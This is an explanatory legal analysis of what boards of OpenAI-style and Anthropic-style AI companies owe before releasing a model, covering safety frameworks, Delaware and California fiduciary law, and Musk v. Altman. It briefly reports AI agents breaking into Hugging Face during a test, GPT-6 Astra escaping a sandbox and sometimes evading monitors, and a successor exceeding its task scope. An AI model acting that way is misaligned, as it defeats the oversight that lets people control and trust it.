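# What Boards of Safety-Mandated AI Companies Owe Before a Major Release

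## Who decides when an AI company releases a new model?

Some companies that build the most capable AI systems have a public purpose as well as a commercial one. Either a nonprofit controls the company, or its charter (the founding document it files with the state) names a public benefit that it must pursue alongside profit. Such a company still has investors who expect a return and managers whose job is to launch products. Its directors (board members) owe it legal duties, and a major release makes those duties harder to fulfill. A release here means making a model or product available outside the company, whether to everyone, in stages, or to selected customers. The strongest models of 2026 can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software, so a bad release could hurt people who never used the product. Delaying a release costs revenue and may send customers to a competitor.

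The two main cases are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both are headquartered in San Francisco and incorporated in Delaware, so the relevant law is mostly Delaware's and California's.

### Boards, officers and owners

In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders elect the board of directors, which holds ultimate authority over the company. The board appoints and can dismiss the officers (the chief executive and other senior managers), but the officers run the business day to day. Most directors of a large company work elsewhere, and the board meets several times a year.

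A nonprofit can earn money, but it has no shareholders and cannot pay profits out to owners. Its directors must use its assets for the purpose in its charter. A public benefit corporation (PBC) has shareholders and may pay them, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit named in its charter.

OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, oversees a for-profit public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group PBC, and was to receive an initial stake in it worth roughly $130 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025). Anthropic is also a PBC. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects members of its board.

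A company can also drop its mandate. Elon Musk started the AI company xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a status that required it to publish a yearly account of its public impact, according to The Decoder. xAI dropped that status in May 2024, according to state records reported by CNBC and cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. A Delaware company can also remove a public benefit from its charter if the board and a majority of the shareholders approve, unless the charter sets a higher bar.

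### From trained model to public product

A company's safety framework largely determines what happens between training and launch. This is its published policy on how it tests for severe risks and which safeguards a release requires. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Laws in California and the European Union now call for similar documents, and OpenAI keeps a separate one, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for that purpose.

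OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tests for three capabilities that could lead to such harm: helping with biological and chemical weapons, conducting cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each capability has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly worsens an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if it opens up a new kind of danger, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too.

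At OpenAI, research and safety staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools attached, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of managers whom the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for deeper study, such as having experts try to break the model. If safeguards are necessary, it also reviews a Safeguards Report, which describes how the harm could occur, what protects against it, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger protections.

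The recommendation goes to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the go/no-go decision and accepts the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the advisory group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the process and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but a normal release does not need the board's approval. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

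Anthropic's arrangement is similar. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then send their decision and the report to the board and the trust, which must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers pose anyway. Anthropic publishes full reports every three to six months rather than with each model, but it also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one.

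OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through these steps in the late summer of 2026, with no clear point at which training ended and testing began. Shortly before, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) recounts that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. Astra had no part in the break-in, but the pause covered some of its training. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and planned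 further tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

OpenAI announced its safeguards decision on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company confirmed the Critical rating, reporting that in expert-led tests the model had broken out of a web browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the computer underneath. As evidence for the protections, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into cyber misuse, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged that the safeguards now sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The announcement attributes its decisions to "we" throughout and names no officer, advisory group or committee, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether the board took part.

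OpenAI released the model in stages, starting 27 days after the first public warning. A limited set of organisations got access on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers.

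Astra still carried some risk at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, records that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers pushed it to. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept a risk of that kind. But later in September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the new agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks.

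A company can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Its board must approve each change, in consultation with the trust. At OpenAI, the leadership decides on changes to the framework after the advisory group makes a recommendation, as it does for releases. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to further development of any Critical model until the company had specified matching safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of the work on Astra, continued others, and announced that it would revise the framework. OpenAI could argue that the controls it drew up that month were the safeguards the framework called for, but it alone judged whether they were good enough.

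### What a company can take back

How much a board must settle before launch depends on how much the company can undo afterwards. Astra is a hosted model, which means it runs on computers OpenAI controls and customers send it requests over the internet. OpenAI can tighten the filters, cut off an account or shut the model down for everyone, and its monitors can stop a task midway. Withdrawing the model prevents further harm of the same kind, but it does not repair harm already done, and it is harder once customers have built their own products on the model.

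Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model acquires in training, it cannot recall the copies. Anyone with the file can run the model on their own hardware or train it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI's testing rules account for this. Before the company publishes weights, its testers may need to retrain the model as an attacker would, and publishing the weights of a model already on the market can require a new review. Theft has much the same effect as publication, which is one reason both companies' frameworks cover security as well as testing.

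Staged access gives a company some of the benefits of a trial, because it can watch how a small group of vetted users behaves and stop before the wider public has the model. The board can step in at each stage. If the company publishes the weights, the board can step in only before the release. Even that can be too late for some harms, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test that OpenAI was running.

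### What directors owe

Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties, meaning they must act for the organisation and its purpose rather than for themselves. In Delaware, the two main duties are care and loyalty.

The duty of care concerns how a board reaches a decision. Directors must inform themselves and deliberate seriously before they vote. Courts find a breach only where directors were grossly negligent, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. In the best-known example, Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, grossly negligent in approving its sale, even though the price was well above the market price. They had approved the sale at a meeting of about two hours, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without reading the merger agreement. A board that relied on a similar briefing to approve a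 powerful model would run a similar risk.

The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the organisation and keep their own interests out of the decision. A director who backs a launch to raise the value of a personal investment in a supplier breaches this duty. So does a director who deliberately ignores a known obligation to act, because Delaware courts treat bad faith as a form of disloyalty. The duty to oversee a company's risks rests on the same principle.

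Courts review most board decisions under the business judgment rule, presuming that directors decided on adequate information, in good faith and without a conflict of interest. Unless a plaintiff brings facts that overturn this presumption, a judge will not ask whether the decision was wise, however badly it turned out. A board can rely on the rule if it studies the test results, questions the safety staff and approves a model that later does harm, or if it delays the model and loses customers to a competitor. A board that never considered whether to release the model cannot rely on the rule, because it made no decision for a court to defer to.

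Delaware's legislature went further in 1986, after the Van Gorkom decision alarmed directors and their insurers. It allowed companies to adopt a charter clause, called an exculpation clause, that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Most large Delaware companies have one. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal gain. Since 2022 it can also protect senior officers, but not against claims by the company itself or derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. A court can still order a board to act or to stop acting, even if the company has such a clause.

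Where a company has such a clause, a director faces little financial risk for merely skimming a safety report, but a great deal for reading it, understanding that the launch would break the law and doing nothing. A lawsuit for damages over a harmful release would probably depend on what the directors knew.

Directors answer for a release that managers prepare, time and usually decide on, and they depend mostly on those managers for what they know about it. Managers choose the tests, write the reports, set the launch date and control the staff who do the testing. In August 2026, the month of Astra's assessment, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to a summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith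 on what officers and experts tell them, and a part-time board has little choice, since it cannot test a model itself. But if all of a board's information comes from the managers planning the launch, it has little chance of discovering that they are wrong, and with Astra it would have had about four weeks to do so.

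## What does a nonprofit board owe its mission before a release?

If shareholders think a board has mishandled a launch, they can sell their shares, vote the directors out or sue. At a nonprofit, nobody has money at stake in how well the directors do their job. The people a nonprofit exists to help are often too scattered to act, and the OpenAI Foundation exists to help everyone. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

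### Care and loyalty without owners

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. Nonprofit directors owe the same two duties to the organisation alone, and its purpose determines what is good for it. Suppose a new model would add $20 billion to the value of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI and also make serious cyberattacks more likely. The Foundation's directors may count the $20 billion only to the extent that it could help the mission, such as by paying for research or grants, and they must count the attacks as harm to the people the Foundation serves.

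The purpose also affects how much directors need to know before they decide. A nonprofit board can learn little from a revenue forecast about whom a model might help or hurt, so a board that approved a launch on that basis would not have met its duty of care.

Section 5231 of California's Corporations Code requires nonprofit directors to act in good faith, in what they believe to be the organisation's best interests, and with the care, "including reasonable inquiry", that an ordinarily prudent person would use in their position. They may rely on reports from officers, lawyers and other experts whom they believe to be competent. But they must ask questions when the circumstances call for it, and they cannot rely on a report if they know something that makes it untrustworthy. If a board had caught its chief executive misstating the result of one safety review, it could not simply take the chief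 executive's word about the next. Directors who meet this standard owe no damages even if their decision defeats the charitable purpose, although separate rules cover self-dealing.

Section 5231 is stricter on paper than Delaware's test of gross negligence, but it applies to California nonprofits, and the OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware one. (California calls its charities "nonprofit public benefit corporations", which are different from for-profit PBCs.) Courts normally judge directors by the law of the state where the organisation is incorporated. However, California's attorney general supervises charities that operate in the state, so section 5231 is a reasonable guide to what that office would expect of the Foundation's directors.

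### The disputed duty of obedience

Some lawyers argue that nonprofit directors also owe a duty of obedience, which means staying faithful to the purpose in the charter. The idea comes from trust law, which requires a trustee to follow the instructions of whoever set up the trust. A New York court relied on it in 1999, when the board of the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital wanted to close the hospital, sell its buildings and spend the proceeds on clinics. The court refused to approve the sale, partly because the clinics would have served a different mission from the hospital's.

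Critics answer that the duty of loyalty already requires directors to follow the organisation's purpose, since a director who ignores it is not loyal to the organisation. The American Law Institute took that view in its 2021 restatement of charity law, and American judges often follow the institute's summaries of the law. Another objection is that a separate duty would tie a charity to its founders' words and encourage judges to overrule directors who know the work better.

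The disagreement matters most when directors are sincere but wrong. Directors might honestly believe that OpenAI must release its models quickly because a less careful company would otherwise dominate the field. A court that tested only their good faith would probably not intervene, while one that enforced a duty of obedience would compare the release with the charter, whatever the directors believed.

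### What Delaware decided in Oberly v. Kirby

Delaware's Supreme Court took a middle course in *Oberly v. Kirby*, a case about a family foundation. Justice Walsh (1991) described how Fred Kirby, a grandson of the founder, secretly gave his wife and four children a vote in choosing the foundation's directors. Together they later removed his three siblings from the board. The siblings sued, and Delaware's attorney general joined them and also challenged a 1985 deal in which the foundation had swapped its shares in Alleghany, a company Fred chaired, for American Express shares. All four Kirbys on the board owned large amounts of Alleghany stock, so they had a personal interest in the deal they approved.

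The attorney general asked the court to apply trust law, which all but forbids such deals. The court applied corporate law instead, because the founder could have set up a trust but had chosen a corporation. Judges could not second-guess the wisdom of a charity's valid decisions any more than they could those of a business.

But the court added a duty that business directors do not face. Because a charity has a limited purpose, its directors owe it "a special duty to advance its charitable goals" and must also protect its assets. They have no power to take an action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals. Delaware law therefore includes much of what supporters of a duty of obedience want, though only for clear threats.

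Fred Kirby still won. The directors had to show that the share swap was fair, and the court found that it was, because the foundation received the market price when other buyers would have demanded a discount. Fred's secrecy had not cost the foundation any money. He had also broken the charter, which required at least three people entitled to elect directors, by remaining the only one for eleven years. He had filled the other places by the time of the lawsuit, so the court had nothing left to order.

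On this reasoning, a court would protect a board that studied the evidence and allowed the launch of a model whose risks experts disputed, but not a board that allowed a launch knowing the model would probably help someone attack a power grid. Many decisions are less clear. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capability, and no Delaware court has decided whether that kind of doubt is an "identifiable" threat. A company's own safety framework could help a court decide. If the framework requires safeguards for a model with certain test results, and the board knowingly allows its release without them, the directors would struggle to argue that they could not identify the danger.

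### When a subsidiary launches the product

OpenAI Group PBC releases OpenAI's models, and the OpenAI Foundation owns only about a quarter of that company, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The Foundation controls the company through its right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation's directors owe it to the mission to use that right carefully. They do not have to run the company, but because they can replace its board, they cannot dismiss a dangerous release as that board's problem.

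To use this power, the Foundation's directors have to learn of a risky release while they can still stop it. They need to know which dangerous capabilities the tests found, whether the company completed the reviews its framework requires, how much risk remains and who accepted it. They also need a way to hear from safety staff who disagree with management.

The board can leave most other matters to the company, including how engineers run the tests, what the product costs and which customers get it first. Managers can also set the launch date, provided it allows time for the reviews. They need not bring a minor update to the board unless it changes the risk.

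In May 2026, the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group differed by only one person. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* called the chance of the nonprofit's board overruling the company's "only a theoretical possibility". The overlap makes it hard for the Foundation's directors to claim they didn't know what the company's board knew. It also divides their loyalties. In Weinberger v. UOP (1983), Delaware's Supreme Court held that people who sit on the boards of both a parent and its subsidiary owe each company their full loyalty. A director who supports a launch at OpenAI Group because investors want it must still be able to justify it to the Foundation as good for the mission.

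Directors can defend almost any release as good for humanity. An early release gives people useful tools and time to adapt to them, while a delay leaves more time to prevent misuse. OpenAI's original 2015 charter was a little more specific. It committed the nonprofit to seek to publish its technology openly where appropriate, but directors still had to decide when to do so.

Directors owe the duty even when the nonprofit's purpose is vague. The Delaware court applied the special duty to the Kirby foundation, whose "religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational purposes" cover almost anything a charity might do. But the vaguer the purpose, the harder it is to show that directors have betrayed it. "Benefit humanity" is enough to condemn a release that would obviously be catastrophic, but it does not help much with a close decision.

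A board can make the mission more specific by turning it into rules. Under a safety framework like OpenAI's, a director, or later a judge, can check whether the company ran the tests, whether the model crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were in place, without deciding what is good for humanity.

### David Schizer's testimony

An expert witness in Musk v. Altman argued for judging a board in much this way. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million. He later sued the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. On 7 May 2026 Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who had run a large nonprofit for three years. Piedmont Exedra reported that Schizer described the duties of nonprofit directors as care, loyalty and fidelity to the mission.

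Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe, because safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission. "What matters is the process issue," he said, according to AIChief. He also called it "a big problem" when a chief executive withholds information about launches from the board, *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports.

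Companies run safety reviews because they do not know beforehand whether a model is safe. A board that excuses a skipped review because nothing went wrong is relying on luck and encouraging managers to skip the next one.

But Schizer was describing how nonprofits customarily behave, not what a court would order. Fred Kirby's case suggests that a Delaware court might do very little about a skipped review that harmed nobody. The board can do more by demanding the missing review, restricting the chief executive's authority over launches, or dismissing the chief executive. Schizer considered dismissal appropriate when a chief executive is not advancing the mission.

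Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour. He estimated he had received $300,000 to $375,000 so far, or 200 to 250 hours' pay. He had never testified as an expert before, and his opinions about OpenAI depended on facts that Molo had asked him to assume. Former directors gave evidence about the GPT-4 Turbo release, but Schizer did not investigate whether Altman had bypassed a review, and the jury made no finding on that question.

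Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, which Musk had also sued, suggested on cross-examination that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to assess a nonprofit board's responsibilities. His reply is fair for the general rule that a required review must take place, but judging whether a particular review was thorough enough would require technical knowledge. Jackson also put the nonprofit's stake in the company at about $200 billion and asked whether a lack of money was holding back any part of the mission. Schizer said that OpenAI could have had more if the board had done its job.

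OpenAI called its own experts, including Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer. The company's lawyers had retained him, according to Compass Lexecon (2026), a consultancy that also worked for OpenAI on the case. Hemel testified that 92 of the 100 largest US charities have for-profit subsidiaries, and that most of the nonprofits he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit has over its own, Local News Matters reported. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, said Schizer was repeatedly wrong and disputed his view that the nonprofit had received a poor deal from Microsoft.

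Their evidence is a good answer to the complaint that OpenAI's structure is abnormal, but it does not address skipped safety reviews. One of Hemel's examples was the trust that runs a school for underprivileged children in Pennsylvania and owns the far larger Hershey chocolate company. The trust's directors can leave decisions about new chocolate bars to Hershey because a bad one is unlikely to harm the children, whereas a bad model could harm the people OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit.

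### Who can enforce the duty?

The state attorney general is the main enforcer of the board's duties. In the Kirby case, Delaware's attorney general objected that beneficiaries should not have to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". Walsh replied that Delaware law clearly gives the attorney general the job of protecting beneficiaries, and that an attorney general who fails to challenge a conflicted deal in effect ratifies it on their behalf.

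California's attorney general has similar powers over charities. In October 2025, both attorneys general negotiated conditions on OpenAI's restructuring and then did not oppose it. The judge in Musk's case kept those decisions from the jury, reasoning in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that nobody from either office would be there to answer questions about them. Approval of a corporate structure does not settle whether a later release serves the mission. An attorney general who learned of a dangerous launch could ask a court to stop it, but would need evidence within weeks, and most of the evidence is inside the company.

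Directors can sue too, and they are more likely to have the evidence. The Delaware court accepted that Fred Kirby's siblings could seek review of his conduct even after he had removed them, but it would consider only harm to the foundation and its beneficiaries or personal gain by Fred and his family. California lets directors and officers of its nonprofits sue over a breach of charitable trust. In Turner v. Victoria (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that directors can continue such a lawsuit after losing their seats, which makes it harder for a board to end a case by removing the person who brought it.

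Donors usually give up control of their money. They have a better claim if they gave it for a specific purpose, because the gift may create a charitable trust, which obliges the recipient to use the money for that purpose. Musk argued that his donations to OpenAI had created one. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring and wrote that the existence of a trust "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. *'Constantly Shifting'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that shortly before the trial she also doubted that she had authority to grant what Musk wanted. Ordinary users lack a donor's claim, and under California law members of the public can sue over a charity's mission only with the attorney general's permission.

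### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), OpenAI had asked the judge to reject Musk's claims for breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment without a trial. She refused in January 2026, as Law360 reported. The trial that began on 27 April covered only part of a larger lawsuit. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping with the breach. He wanted them to give up as much as $134 billion, which he said should go to the charity, and Altman and Brockman to be removed.

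Musk did not ask the court in any of these claims to decide whether OpenAI should have released a particular model. Safety came up as evidence that the company had abandoned its mission, so even a victory for Musk would have settled little about what a board must do before a launch.

The jury did not get that far. Musk had two or three years to sue, depending on the claim (The Ringer, 2026), and he filed the federal case in August 2024. OpenAI argued that he was too late because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the company had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its limits on investors' profits. The judge had twice left this dispute for the jury.

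On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal reported that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The jury was advisory, so the judge did not have to follow its verdict, but she accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. The claim against Microsoft also failed. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive", saying it confirmed that Musk had held the claims back to use against a competitor. Molo called it "technical". Because the jury decided only that the suit was late, the verdict left open whether OpenAI had broken any duty to its mission.

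Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). Other claims in the lawsuit were still undecided, so Molo planned to ask the judge for permission to appeal immediately. The judge suggested that an appeal would be hard to win (Fortune, 2026) and said that substantial evidence supported the verdict (The Decoder, 2026).

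An advisory jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, the law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law in *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). The appeal would therefore concern the judge's own findings, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that Musk had filed the appeal or that the Ninth Circuit had ruled. If he won, the case would probably return to the lower court for proceedings on the questions the jury never reached.

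## May a company's directors put safety ahead of shareholders' returns?

The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, but OpenAI Group, the company that releases the models, has raised billions of dollars from investors who expect a profit. How much of that profit its directors may give up for safety depends mainly on the company's charter. Directors have the least freedom under an ordinary charter, the kind most Delaware companies have.

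### Under an ordinary charter

The best-known Delaware case on this point, eBay v. Newmark (2010), concerned Craigslist, a website that publishes most classified advertisements for free. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, owned most of the shares. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004 and launched a competing site in the United States in 2007. Newmark and Buckmaster responded with several defences, including a "poison pill" that would dilute the holdings of anyone who bought too many shares. They argued that they wanted to preserve Craigslist's culture of public service, even after their deaths.

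Chancellor William Chandler struck the plan down. He wrote that directors who choose to run a for-profit corporation must promote its value for the shareholders, and that "the 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that". He did not order Craigslist to charge for its advertisements, and eBay had not asked him to. The plan failed largely because the directors admitted that they were not trying to make the company more valuable.

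An AI company's board would have the same problem if it recorded that a delay would cost shareholders money in both the short and long run, and that it was delaying anyway to protect the public. It would be much legally safer if it recorded that a harmful release would probably bring lawsuits, stricter regulation and lost customers, even if it delayed the same model for the same length of time.

Courts give directors a lot of room to argue that a decision serves long-term value, because directors choose how far ahead to look. In Paramount v. Time (1989), Delaware's Supreme Court let the publisher Time turn down a cash offer of $200 a share so that it could buy the film company Warner. Directors lose most of this freedom only when they sell control of the company and must then seek the best price. Delaying a launch is a far smaller sacrifice than the one Time's shareholders made, and the business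 judgment rule would normally protect that decision.

The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, write that managers of ordinary companies can get away with giving up profit to benefit the public if they do it modestly, subtly or occasionally. An AI company that repeatedly held back its best models would be giving up large profits openly.

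Most shareholders own shares in many companies, so they can also lose from a reckless release that harms the wider economy. In McRitchie v. Zuckerberg (2024), Meta shareholder James McRitchie argued that the company's directors had pursued its profit in ways that harmed society and the economy, and so reduced the value of shareholders' other investments. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed the case. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that one company and need not protect shareholders' other investments.

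An index fund that owns shares in an AI developer and in fifty banks cannot require the developer to consider the banks' losses from a cyberattack. The developer's directors can consider those losses if they expect them to hurt the company too, for example through lawsuits. Otherwise, an ordinary charter gives them little basis for spending shareholders' money to prevent the losses.

### Under a public benefit charter

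Delaware's public benefit statute removes that limit. Under sections 362 and 365 of the state's General Corporation Law, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. For an AI company, the people affected include victims of a cyberattack who have never used its model. The directors can count those victims' losses in full, even if the company would never have to pay for them.

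The statute sets no weights. Fried and Reiter suggest that directors could give each interest a third, or give shareholders 20% and the other two 40% each. No Delaware court has explained how to choose. But a board is equally free to favour investors. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, warned that Delaware law lets a PBC's board "choose profit over purpose", even if a nonprofit picked the directors. Both had signed an open letter against OpenAI's restructuring, but investors' lawyers read the statute in much the same way.

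Section 365 protects a balancing decision if the directors informed themselves, had no conflicting interest and did not reach a result that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Almost any decision to launch or delay would meet the last condition, since it requires only that one sensible person would approve. The other two, which resemble the conditions of the business judgment rule, are harder to meet. Owning shares in the PBC is not by itself a conflict, so a director with a large shareholding can still vote on a launch.

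Directors who fail this test will rarely have to pay damages. The statute does not treat a failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict of interest, and OpenAI Group's charter has an exculpation clause that shields directors from damages for breaches that are neither. A court could still order the board to act differently.

Few people can sue over how the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) balance safety against shareholders' returns. Under section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of an unlisted PBC can do so. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). At that valuation, a 2% stake would be worth $25 billion. Microsoft, which owned about 27% after the restructuring, could sue alone, but most employees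 who hold shares could not. Victims of an attack have no claim under the statute, because directors owe no duty to people who merely benefit from the company's public purpose.

The board of a public benefit corporation can almost always choose safety, but the statute seldom requires it to. A court might intervene if directors ignored the evidence, or if the danger was so obvious that no sensible person would have gone ahead. Even then, a large shareholder would have to sue, and most of them invested to make money.

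### OpenAI's mission-only clause

Dorff and Whitmer argued that OpenAI's mission would come first only if the new company's charter required it. Four months later, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made such a requirement a condition of not opposing the restructuring. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests. On other matters, such as what to charge for ChatGPT, they balance interests like the board of any public benefit corporation.

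Under the charter, directors fulfill their fiduciary duties by complying with the clause, and neither directors nor officers are liable for complying or for helping others comply. An investor who lost money because of a delay would have to show that the issue was not really one of safety or security.

In its agreement with OpenAI's nonprofit, the California Attorney General (2025) describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law. That section puts the board in charge of a company's business except where the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. That exception gives OpenAI a basis for restricting what its directors may consider.

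An investor could still object that section 365 requires every PBC's board to balance three interests, so a board that considers only one is not complying. OpenAI's charter addresses this by introducing the clause as the result of considering "the appropriate balance" of the three, so the company in effect balanced them once, in advance, for every safety decision. No Delaware court has ruled on whether a charter can do that. OpenAI would have a good case, because Delaware courts generally treat a charter as a contract and investors could read this one before they bought shares.

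It is less clear which decisions involve "safety and security issues." The California agreement includes everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, as well as the company board's own decisions on those issues. Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service, describes the clause as covering OpenAI's technology as well as the enterprise. Whether to release a model that can break into hospital computers is plainly a safety issue. But Fried and Reiter point out that many AI projects raise some question of safety, so directors could often put profit aside. Cutting the testing budget, or training a model in a cheaper way that makes it harder to monitor, is both a commercial decision and a safety decision.

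Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls it unfortunate that the clause does not explicitly cover other decisions on which investors and the public may disagree, such as lobbying. The group reported that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

A more serious gap is that the clause binds the board of directors but mentions officers only when protecting them from liability. At OpenAI the chief executive or a delegate normally decides on a release, without a board vote. An officer who let revenue influence that decision might not break the clause. The directors could close the gap by applying the same rule to everyone who acts for them. Otherwise they cannot keep shareholders' interests out of safety decisions, because the managers who make most of those decisions would be free to consider them.

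The clause requires directors to choose the option that serves the mission, which could be an early release rather than the safest option. It also does not clearly stop them from counting revenue as a way to pay for the mission. A director who says "we need this money for safety research" is not, at least on paper, considering the shareholders' interests. The same reasoning could justify almost any profitable launch, so a court would need to determine whether the directors had a real plan for the money or invented the reason afterwards.

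### Who could enforce the clause?

The OpenAI Foundation has the strongest position because, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains, it can replace OpenAI Group's directors at any time. It does not need to prove in court that they broke the clause. But almost all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would mostly be deciding whether to replace themselves.

The attorneys general can act through the Foundation. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission. California can also enforce its agreement with the nonprofit in San Francisco's Superior Court. In that agreement, the nonprofit promised that the company's charter would contain the clause. California would have a straightforward case if OpenAI deleted the clause. If the clause stayed but the company's directors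 ignored it, the state would probably have to show that the Foundation's directors had neglected their own duties.

OpenAI Group cannot change the mission-only clause without the Foundation's written approval. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the company's mission, but the notice requirement does not mention changes to the clause that leave the mission unchanged. Not For Private Gain reports no known amendment to the charter as of September 2026.

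Other shareholders might sue on the company's behalf, arguing that the directors had violated the charter. The 2% minimum applies to lawsuits about balancing, so it might not apply to a clause that forbids balancing, though no court has decided this either. Few investors would want to bring the case, because the clause costs them money when it works. An employee who owns shares and worries about safety might be a more likely plaintiff.

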